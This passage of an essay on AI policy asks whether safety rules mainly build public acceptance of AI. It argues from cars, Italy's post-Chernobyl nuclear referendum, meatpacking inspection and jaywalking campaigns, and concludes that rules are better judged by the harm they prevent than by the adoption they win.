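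Cars give this argument little support. Cincinnati's voters rejected speed governors while road deaths were soaring, but those deaths came one or two at a time, and millions of voters owned cars. Nuclear power may be a better guide to how the public would respond to a single vast accident. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and by 1990 the country had closed its last plant. But Italy could replace the electricity with other fuels and imports. A society that relied on AI for most of its office work would find AI much harder to give up, which is a reason to expect tighter rules after a disaster, but not necessarily a ban.

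The largest American meatpackers supported federal inspection to win back customers who had lost confidence. *Boiler Wrecks* recounts that they came to support it after Upton Sinclair exposed conditions in meatpacking plants, provided that taxpayers paid for it. AI companies don't need to win back customers, since use has kept growing while trust has fallen. Rules adopted now could at most protect the public's tolerance of AI, which a future accident might destroy, and nobody can measure that benefit beforehand.

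A more basic objection is that adoption is the wrong goal if the main worry is safety. The public can come to tolerate a product that has become no safer. The jaywalking campaigns of the 1920s tried to shift blame for road deaths onto pedestrians, and an AI company could likewise blame its users for accidents. A rule can also save many lives without persuading anybody to buy the product, as the federal vehicle standards probably did.

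People who fear a catastrophe would judge a rule by the harm it prevents, and they might be glad if it also slowed the spread of the riskiest systems. A rule that halved the chance of a disaster and reduced the number of AI users by a tenth would fail the test implied by Prabhakar's comparison to brakes. Most people in the survey Lawfare cites would presumably still accept it.
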